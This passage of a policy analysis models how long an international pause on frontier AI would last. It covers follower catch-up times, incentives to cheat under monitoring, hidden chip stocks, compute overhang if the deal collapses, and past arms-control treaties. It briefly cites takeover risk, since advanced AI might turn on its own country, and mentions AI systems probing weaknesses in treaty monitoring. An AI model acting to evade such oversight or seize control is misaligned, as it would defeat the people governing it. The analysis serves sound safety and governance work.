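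In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind and had been keeping pace with the leader. If the gap is 100 points, the follower was advancing by 100/6, or 16.7, points a month. If 13.3 of those points came from copying and 3.4 from its own research, then *d* is 0.133, *dG*₀/*a* is about 3.9, and the formula gives a catch-up time of twelve months.

| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Points a month from copying | Points a month from own research |
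|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in six months but takes another six to close the rest. Over the year it gains 100 points, half of what it would have gained if the leader had kept going.

These figures assume the follower's own research speed stays constant. Gan's full model adds growing compute and better research tools, and Gan sets the copying rate so that a follower six months behind still takes twelve months to catch up. At that rate, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If it supplied 41%, catching up would take 7.6 months, and if it supplied nothing, six months. A follower that copied nothing but had as many chips as the leader would need 4.4 months, because it would repeat the leader's last six months of work with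 today's larger stock of chips.

A government can lengthen the catch-up time by restricting the follower's chips or protecting the leader's secrets. In the full model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the copying rate raises it to 14.9 months. These gains are modest given how difficult the policies are. The formula also leaves out the theft of a finished AI model.

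### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader continues at a reduced speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*. The follower never overtakes if *v* is at least *a*. If *v* is lower, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches its final goal first. In the example, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's previous speed.

A leader that ran at half speed would therefore stay ahead indefinitely, but its lead would shrink from 100 points to 37. If it then halted, the follower could catch up in 6.8 months instead of twelve, leaving the leader about five fewer months for a later pause.

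In the full model, the leader keeps its lead if it gives at least 0.86% of its compute to capability research, compared with the usual 50%. This is enough because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and on Gan's square-root assumption the leader can match that with less than 2% of its usual research compute. If the leader gives only 0.5%, the follower passes it after about 20 months. Staying just above 0.86% is also risky, because the catch-up time falls almost to zero. At 5%, the catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months.

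### When both sides pause

A leader that pauses alone has to restart within twelve months or lose its lead. If the follower pauses too, the gap stays the same and the pause can last longer.

Either side could still cheat, and in Gan's model cheating gets easier with time because the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumes work at the start of the pause needs twelve months to catch up. If it waits a year, it has four times as many chips and needs 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart. Inspectors who take ten months to find a secret programme would therefore find it in time if the follower cheated at the start of the pause, but not if it waited a year.

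Gan models how long two governments would choose to stay in such an agreement. Each country gets a value of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Monitoring that produces an average of *m* findings of cheating a month lowers each country's value by 27*m*. Cheating that needs *w* months to succeed goes undetected for that long with probability e^(−*mw*). If inspectors find it in time, the other country restarts and both race again.

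The agreement holds only if countries expect to gain no more from cheating than from pausing honestly. Successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than a race and honest pausing is worth 1.5 more, so the chance of success must not exceed 1.5/2.2, or 68%. That requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. The burden of monitoring must also not exceed the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating, which limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that in month 18.9. From then on, the burden of enough monitoring to deter cheating would exceed what the countries gain from the agreement.

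| Version of the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the leader's amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where a six-month lead would be decisive | Never |
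| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the mutual pause less dangerous, so each country gains more from staying in the agreement and less from cheating. When monitoring costs half as much, the example ends at month 31.8 for a different reason. The planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country that began cheating after month 31.8 would not catch up before the pause ended.

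Plan A's pause would last five years, longer than any of these versions. For the pause to hold that long, monitoring would have to become faster or cheaper during it, or the two countries would have to stop adding chips. In Gan's model, catch-up time would not fall if the stock of chips stayed constant during the pause.

### How much depends on assumptions

The dates are far less certain than the mechanism. Gan says that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control, and different inputs change the result drastically. If the risks of catastrophe come from Gan's own takeoff model instead of being assumed, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. In a milder version of the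 scenario, the agreement is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

Deterrence in the example is also weak. At the lowest level of monitoring that works, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if the countries put everything they gained from the agreement into monitoring, an attempt that began on the first day would have a 51% chance of success. Governments that thought their survival was at stake would probably demand better odds.

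The paper's own numbers also give reason to doubt that being overtaken matters. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months. The follower passes the leader after a year, but it then has nobody to copy and progresses slowly through its own research. The leader restarts with a huge stock of chips and reaches top-expert-level AI in month 39.6, before the follower does. If all that counts is who reaches that level first, this follower gains nothing by cheating. How soon it overtakes the leader matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it for cyberattacks.

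That result depends on a very weak follower. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. China is probably stronger than that. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, compared with $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). China's total is therefore about 4% of America's, not counting state money. If compute were proportional to investment, the follower in Gan's model would catch up in nine to twelve months. A follower with as many chips as the leader would reach top-expert-level AI in less than two years, long before the leader restarted.

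The six- and twelve-month figures are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. Its staff worked out these proposals in about a week and called them tentative. Gan calculates the 81% as the level of copying that would make the two figures consistent, so it doesn't measure how much Chinese developers actually copy.

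### Measured gaps in 2026

The lead is easier to measure than the catch-up time. A common method is to take the follower's score on a set of tests, find the first leading model that scored as high, and count the months between the two models. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the method to an index from the company Artificial Analysis. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese models with older American ones, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the institute's estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a figure for cybersecurity alone.

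Many of these figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

| Source | Who is behind the American frontier | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 on average |
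| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 3.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV, July 2026 | Leading Chinese open-weight models | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models | 3 to 6 in September, possibly growing to 9 |

The assumed six months fits well within this range. Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro close to the newest American models, but CAISI's private tests put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also found the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis found it roughly constant. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, but developers also find it harder to prepare a model for tests they have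 never seen.

The measured gap also depends on the date, because it is smallest when a follower releases a model and can widen until the follower's next release. The Korea Times reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released better models. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models, which developers on both sides have.

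Some analysts report the gap as a percentage, which can make it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. In November the best Chinese model was 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. These percentages don't convert into months, because strong models all score near the top of an easy test but spread out on a hard one.

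None of these measurements shows how long a halted leader would stay ahead, since that depends on how much the follower copies. In autumn 2026, American companies made distillation harder, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers were struggling with this and might fall further behind. But at about the same time, the US government made it harder for them to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, so nobody can tell how much of the slowdown came from less copying.

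If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, then under the constant-speed formula the follower takes twice as long as the lead to catch up. A lead of four to nine months would last eight to eighteen months, compared with four to nine if the follower copied nothing. A halt by America alone could therefore provide the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for only if the lead is near the top of the measured range and Chinese developers depend heavily on copying. It could not provide the many years that Lifland wants.

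A single American company would have much less time. On Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the first Anthropic and OpenAI models to reach its level. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below a Google model that was eight weeks older, though the difference was well within the margin of error. If one company halted alone, its rivals might overtake it within one or two release cycles. A project that brought the American companies together would remove that threat and leave China as the nearest rival.

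If China joined as well, the nearest rivals would be other countries and companies, many of them starting from open-weight models. They might start no further behind in capability, but they would have far less compute for their own research. In the constant-speed example, a rival with the same gap and copying rate but a tenth of the follower's own research speed would need 28 months to catch up instead of 12. That would leave much more time for alignment research, though still less than half of Plan A's five-year pause.

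## Better algorithms and uncounted chips as limits on the time

A rival with few chips needs a long time to catch up, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs. They do the same for a secret project. How long an agreement keeps dangerous AI out of reach therefore depends on how quickly algorithms improve and how many chips go uncounted.

### How a limit on training works

Most proposed agreements restrict training AI models more tightly than using them, because training is easier to see. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

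The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to perform 10²² calculations and about four years to perform 10²⁴. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore makes the ban on large runs hard to evade.

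The ban only helps if training a dangerous AI takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold every year, then in three years a permitted run could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations today. Governments could lower the limit to 10²³, but 16 chips can perform that many calculations in about five months. Governments would then also have to lower the cap on unmonitored chips, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Barnett thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

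### Estimates of how fast the requirement falls

Barnett reports that published estimates of the yearly improvement range from 3 to 60 times. The lowest comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the computation language models need to reach a given score at predicting ordinary text had fallen about threefold a year. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the fall was about sixfold a year, using a scale that combines many tests of ability. An estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, is 16 to 60 times. It measures how much less computation later models need to match a capability that an earlier model has reached.

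The estimates differ partly because they count different improvements. A measure of text prediction captures progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but it misses much of the later progress, such as gains from reinforcement learning. Broader tests include those gains, but scores also rise when developers prepare their models for the tests. Comparisons of old and new models can also count better training data, including data written by a stronger model, as better algorithms.

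The highest figures are therefore most relevant to a hidden project that copies what others have already built. A project trying to go beyond every existing model has nothing to copy, so the figures of 3 or 6 are probably a better guide. All these figures describe a period when humans did most of the research, and progress could be faster once AI systems do it.

### How long until hidden chips are enough

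Suppose that the chips outside an agreement provide a fraction *f* of the computing power that dangerous AI needs on the day the agreement starts. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, the requirement after *t* years is 1/*g*ᵗ of what it was. The excluded chips become sufficient when 1/*g*ᵗ equals *f*, which happens after

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, which leaves 1.5% hidden. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the same project, quotes a more detailed estimate. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, so 1.5% is a pessimistic assumption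 by the plan's own standards. The formula gives these times in years:

| Hidden share | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Better chip tracking would add relatively little time. Halving the number of hidden chips adds about eight months if efficiency improves threefold a year, but only two months if it improves sixtyfold a year. Halving the pace of algorithmic progress, so that a year's improvement takes two years, would double every number in the table.

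Some chips are already unaccounted for. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites press reports that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. Plan A already allows for uncounted chips, and its median estimate for a hidden Chinese project is much larger, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

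The table also depends on how many chips dangerous AI would need. Plan A's 1.5% is a share of all the world's AI chips, whereas *f* in the formula is a share of what dangerous AI needs, so the two are equal only if dangerous AI would need every AI chip in the world. If it needed a tenth of them, the hidden chips would be 15% of the requirement and would be enough after 1.7 years at threefold improvement, 1.1 years at sixfold and less than six months at sixtyfold. If it needed ten times today's supply, the times would be 5.9, 3.6 and 1.6 years.

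### Why Plan A's authors expect more than a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to achieve an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The formula gives ten years for that share only if efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Plan A must therefore assume that the hidden project would improve its methods much more slowly than AI developers have so far.

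One of their two main reasons is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says it is "really hard to make very rapid AI progress on tiny amounts of compute". He expects a hidden project to pose little threat within a couple of years, though it could do "all sorts of things" over decades.

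The other reason is that Plan A would leave the hidden project less to copy. The plan requires companies to publish their research, which would give the project their new algorithms. To limit this, the plan would steer companies towards making progress with more chips rather than better methods. As a reply on *Additional research for Plan A* puts it, algorithms diffuse to covert projects but compute doesn't.

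Gan's assumption that the pace of research grows with the square root of research compute shows how much difference a shortage of chips could make. With 1.5% of the chips, a project that copied nothing would advance at 12% of the usual pace. If pace grew with the fourth root instead, it would advance at 35%. The hidden 1.5% would then become sufficient after these numbers of years:

| Pace at which the hidden project's methods improve | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 60 times a year |
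|---|---|---|---|
| The usual pace, because it can copy everything | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Half the usual pace | 7.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 35% (fourth root) | 10.9 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 12% (square root) | 31 | 19 | 8.4 |

More than a decade is therefore a reasonable estimate if the project has to do its own research and that research depends heavily on chips. If the project can copy new methods as fast as the rest of the world invents them, the estimate is at least several years too high. The calculation also assumes that the project's stock of chips stays constant.

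Detection could stop a hidden project before it gets that far. In a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, Plan A gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. Plan A concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. The reader disagrees, arguing that China could gain from an agreement that slows America even if China's secret project failed. That would make China more likely to attempt a secret project, but no more likely to succeed.

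Kokotajlo also responds to people who think a small hidden project could build superintelligence in two years. He argues that if so little computing power were enough, the main developers, with vastly more, would get there in a few months without an agreement. The square-root assumption gives a similar ratio, since two years at 12% of the usual pace equals about three months at full pace. His argument is a good reason to prefer an agreement to a race even on pessimistic assumptions, but on those assumptions the agreement would gain less than two years, far short of Plan A's goal of ten.

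### How much computation new algorithms need

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers evidence on whether a shortage of chips would slow research. It covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each one, Barnett read the original paper, added up the computation used for all the models the researchers trained, and recorded the combined speed of their chips. Some papers did not give enough detail for both figures.

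Many important ideas took little computation to develop. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations in 2017, on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of computation, because they made existing calculations run more efficiently without changing the result. Some of these still needed many chips at once for a short time. ZeRO, a method of training a model across many chips, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

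Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on computation would have prevented. A cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have prevented only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

If losing half of the innovations halved the pace of progress, the hidden 1.5% would be enough after 7.6, 4.7 or 2.1 years, as in the second row of the table above. This conversion is crude because the study counts every innovation equally, even though losing the transformer would have mattered far more than losing a minor improvement.

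However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total computation used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew by a factor of about 2.1. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ calculations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow progress. Scher and colleagues' ban also starts at 10²⁴ calculations, but applies to a single training run, while Barnett's totals cover all the experiments in a paper. Researchers could therefore still do many of those experiments under the treaty.

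A hidden project of the size expected in Plan A would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than 1,000 chips, and could run the experiments behind the median innovation of 2028 many times over. On this evidence, a lack of chips would prevent few individual discoveries.

But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each idea built on, and most of the later work needed to check that an idea still works in a large model. Researchers short of chips might compensate by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner. The study also excludes closed models and methods used after pretraining, so it may not describe the newest frontier systems well.

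The 36 innovations also came from many different groups. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 that the study lists for its model, and Barnett suspects that even this overstates its share, since developers tend to cite their own work. Unless it could read other groups' papers, an isolated project would need its own staff to come up with all of these ideas. That might take years, even if the project had enough chips for any one of them.

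Some ideas may also be of little use without a lot of computing power. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan claims that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gives no source. If that is right, much of what the large developers publish would not help a small project. A new type of AI that needed little computation from the start would be a much bigger threat to the agreement, and the steady improvement of current methods doesn't show how likely one is.

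### Restrictions on research

Because chip limits may not slow algorithmic progress enough, some proposals would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues would ban research towards superintelligence and work that makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and using reports from whistleblowers. Barnett would allow research on narrow uses of AI but restrict work on general capabilities and on distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate sites.

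Barnett thinks some restrictions of this kind are necessary to restrain AI for "more than a few months". The closing-time formula gives a period that short only on pessimistic assumptions, such as sixtyfold improvement and a dangerous model that needs a tenth of the world's chips. With threefold or sixfold improvement, an agreement that left research alone could last one to four years, or up to six if only 0.1% of chips were hidden. Even then, restrictions would be valuable, because halving the pace of research would double the time.

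Plan A relies less on secrecy. Governments would see all the research at the big data centres and could agree to ban dangerous work, but researchers could still share ideas freely. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion considers this a serious gap, because somebody could publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wants penalties for sharing advanced methods, noting that the United States has restricted publications on military radar since the Second World War and has even stricter rules for nuclear weapons. Those rules aimed to keep knowledge from rivals, but an AI agreement would also need the rivals to stop learning it.

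One participant in the same discussion warns that restricting publication would also make it harder for the public to assess the risks of AI and developers' claims that their systems are safe. Another points out that if American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm, and each could then use it in secret. Keeping the algorithm from everyone else would reduce the number of parties able to cheat, but the two governments that still could would have the most chips.

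Enforcement is another difficulty. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research programmes. Barnett argues that because few people can advance the frontier, other governments might notice if a secret project recruited the best of them. This check on secret projects would disappear if AI systems could do the research.

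Some people object to the amount of state control involved. Astral Codex Ten says cheap measures could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms, but stopping that improvement entirely might take interventions that seem authoritarian or a general economic slowdown. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks even Plan A's monitoring, which would let two governments watch the world's computing power in real time, is at least as frightening as superintelligence.

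A ban could also restrict alignment research, because inspectors would struggle to tell it from capability research. If regulators granted exemptions more freely, algorithms would improve faster and researchers would have less time.

A variant proposed in the AI Futures Project's discussion would severely restrict the supply of chips but not algorithms, which avoids most of these problems. Its proposer thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years "in many worlds". But if efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 14 million in 15 years. The variant can therefore succeed only if a shortage of chips drastically slows research, and Barnett's study gives little reason to expect that unless the shortage is extreme.

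Governments can correct some mistakes in an agreement later, but not all. Barnett classes subverted chip monitoring as reversible and untracked chips as difficult to reverse. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can erase knowledge of a published method. A trained model is nearly as hard to take back, since people can copy it easily and no government could prove to others that it had deleted every copy. If such a model could do AI research, a hidden project with a stolen copy would not need to wait for cheaper training.

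Hidden projects are also much more worrying if Plan A begins deep into an intelligence explosion, according to a reply on *Additional research for Plan A*. In the scenario, Plan A begins about a year before AI automates coding.

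## What happens to the time gained if the agreement ends early

Hidden projects can defeat an agreement while it is in force, but its members can also end it themselves. The result then depends on the overhang, which is the unused chips and methods that have built up during the agreement. Plan A would let the overhang grow for ten years. It would hold software just short of an intelligence explosion but let countries keep building data centres, because progress that relies on more chips is probably safer.

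In July 2026 Tom Davidson objected, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, that a collapse of the agreement could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had paused. The danger would come mainly from unused computing power, which would speed up any intelligence explosion that followed. Unused algorithms would add to it, because Plan A's governing body would ban published ones it considered too dangerous, and a member that cheated could adopt them all at once. Each year, more countries and companies would also acquire enough chips for an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this build-up would destabilise the pause itself, since a government that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat first.

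### How much faster an explosion would be

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's forecast that the world's stock of computing power will grow by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in each year from 2030 to 2033. Over the first three years, the stock grows by 2.1 orders, a factor of about 126, which he rounds to 100. One more year at 0.7 and six at about 0.2 add 1.9 orders by 2040, a factor of about 80, which he also rounds to 100. Over the ten years, the stock grows by a factor of about 10,000.

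He also uses the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With a hundredfold increase in compute, or two tenfold increases, an explosion in 2033 would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030. By 2040, compute would have increased tenfold four times, making an explosion 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, which he gives as about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

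The result is sensitive to the factor of five. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research ideas, estimates that cutting compute tenfold slows an explosion sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Gan's square-root assumption implies a factor of 3.2 for the same cut.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
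| 5 (Davidson) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (AI Futures Project) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (upper end of its interval) | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are very uncertain because nobody has seen what researchers do with 10,000 times as many chips. Kokotajlo expects a smaller overhang. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he spoke of roughly 10 or perhaps 100 times as much compute when the agreement breaks down, which would make an intelligence explosion 5 or 25 times as fast, respectively.

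Some research steps also need serial time, because researchers have to wait for results however much compute they have. Suppose that 5% of a one-year explosion, about 18 days, is spent waiting. Even if everything else went 625 times as fast, the explosion would take 19 days instead of 14 hours. With 20% waiting, it would take 74 days. The factor of five already allows for some delay, since ten times the compute might otherwise give ten times the speed. But it sets no limit on the speed, and fixed waiting times would. They are a good reason to doubt that a year of progress could fit into a day, but developers would still have only weeks or a few months for a stage that would otherwise have taken a year.

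An agreement that ends early can therefore delay superintelligence and still leave researchers with less of the most valuable time. If an intelligence explosion would have run from January 2030 to January 2031, and the agreement delays its start to January 2033 but shortens it to two weeks, superintelligence arrives two years later. Researchers gain three years with weaker systems but lose almost all of the year in which they could have studied systems close to superintelligence.

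### The threat to destroy data centres

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem, which Davidson had raised in comments on a draft. It proposes that if the deal breaks down, governments should destroy the data centres built since it began, so that any new race starts roughly where the old one stopped. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. Each side could keep as many chips in protected storage as it had before the deal.

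The idea resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. Under their proposal, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, sees an advantage in Plan A's version because each of a few powers could shut down computing for everyone, but none could cut off only the people it disliked (comment in thezvi, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026).

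Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Inspectors might need several days to notice a violation. By then the explosion could be over, or the cheater could have copied its model and methods to a safe place. The cheater could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, and send troops to defend its data centres. A third power would make the arrangement even harder. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centres, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them, and China and Europe could cheat together.

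Davidson's greatest worry is that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops either country from attacking, but here it would protect a country that cheated. If the United States broke the agreement and China destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own too. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but their protected reserves would be 80% and 8% of the pre-deal stock, so mutual destruction would widen the American lead from less than two to one to ten to one. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. That could mean destroying most of the physical economy, and Davidson expects far more resistance to this than Nvidia put up to export controls on its chips.

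Retaliation would still gain China something, because with only the old chips left, the intelligence explosion might again take months instead of days. But its leaders would have to value those months more than most of their economy, and decide within days. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

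If nobody retaliates, a breakdown also leaves China much stronger than before the deal, with nearly as many chips as the United States and the same algorithms. Davidson thinks Chinese dominance would be dire, but that Plan A raises the risk of it by much less than it lowers the risk of an AI takeover. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the US government refuse the deal.

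### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would ban new AI chips and chip factories but let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the agreement then broke down, an intelligence explosion would run on no more chips than one at the start of the agreement.

Davidson thinks this kind of progress is probably more dangerous while the agreement lasts. Developers with few chips may have to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read, whereas those with plenty can run very large models that reason in text people can read and check. Algorithms would also leak to hidden projects. He would limit this through stronger security, a preference for methods that work only on a large scale, and software designed to run badly on other projects' hardware.

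Davidson's best argument for starting with a chip freeze is that governments can reverse it. If software progress proves unsafe, they can permit more chips, although building them takes time. If they begin with Plan A and find that they cannot verify it, they must persuade owners to destroy enormously valuable data centres. Davidson remains unsure which approach is safer. The AI Futures Project lists a version that limits compute among the plans it would like to see worked out, partly because that version would be easier to enforce.

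It is also uncertain how much time a chip freeze would gain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a by-product of investment in compute. If this model is right, algorithmic progress would slow along with the chip supply, and the freeze could last a long time. The model also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, which is the danger Plan A is meant to prevent. Barnett's study of past innovations suggests a smaller slowdown in algorithmic progress.

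### How long arms control agreements have lasted

Astral Codex Ten uses nuclear treaties to argue that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. START and its successor New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades between them, while the deal restricting Iran's nuclear programme "barely made it two years". Six well-known agreements show how much lifetimes vary:

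| Agreement | Signed | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (warships) | 1922 | 1936 | Japan gave notice |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 2019 | The United States withdrew after Russian violations |
| START | 1991 | 2009 | It expired |
| New START | 2010 | 2026 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired three years later |
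| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | 2018 | The United States withdrew |

In five of the six cases, a member left or suspended its participation. If we count New START only until 2023, the six agreements lasted 110 years in total, so this happened about once every 22 years, or 4.5% a year. At that rate, an agreement has a 79% chance of surviving for five years and a 63% chance of surviving for the ten that Plan A needs. Six famous treaties are not a fair sample, and the AI Futures Project wants more research on how often such agreements break down.

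An agreement can also stop working before its official end date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and Russian inspectors made 18 visits a year under New START before the pandemic, but Putin halted inspections in 2023, and some people then called it a "zombie" treaty. A nuclear arsenal grows slowly enough for satellites to reveal most changes. Three years without inspections would be far more dangerous in AI, where a cheater might need only weeks.

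The end of a nuclear treaty is also less abrupt than the end of an AI agreement would be. Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, according to PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire* (2026). Trump did not take up the offer, but neither country could gain a decisive advantage within a month of the treaty's end, whereas AI developers with a large overhang might. Monica Toft, a political scientist, told Tufts Now (2026) that without a treaty's transparency each side plans for the worst case. In AI, the worst case could be that a rival gains a decisive advantage within days.

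An AI agreement would also have to be strict much sooner than nuclear arms control was. The superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, but START cut the strategic arsenals and set up a new verification system only in 1991, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Plan A needs intrusive inspections almost from the start.

Kokotajlo gives a reason to expect an AI agreement to last longer than a nuclear one. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, whereas he thinks that under current conditions advanced AI probably would, so each government has a selfish reason to hold back. But that reason only restrains leaders who believe in the danger, and after a long pause without a disaster, a new president may decide the danger was exaggerated.

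### Planned exits

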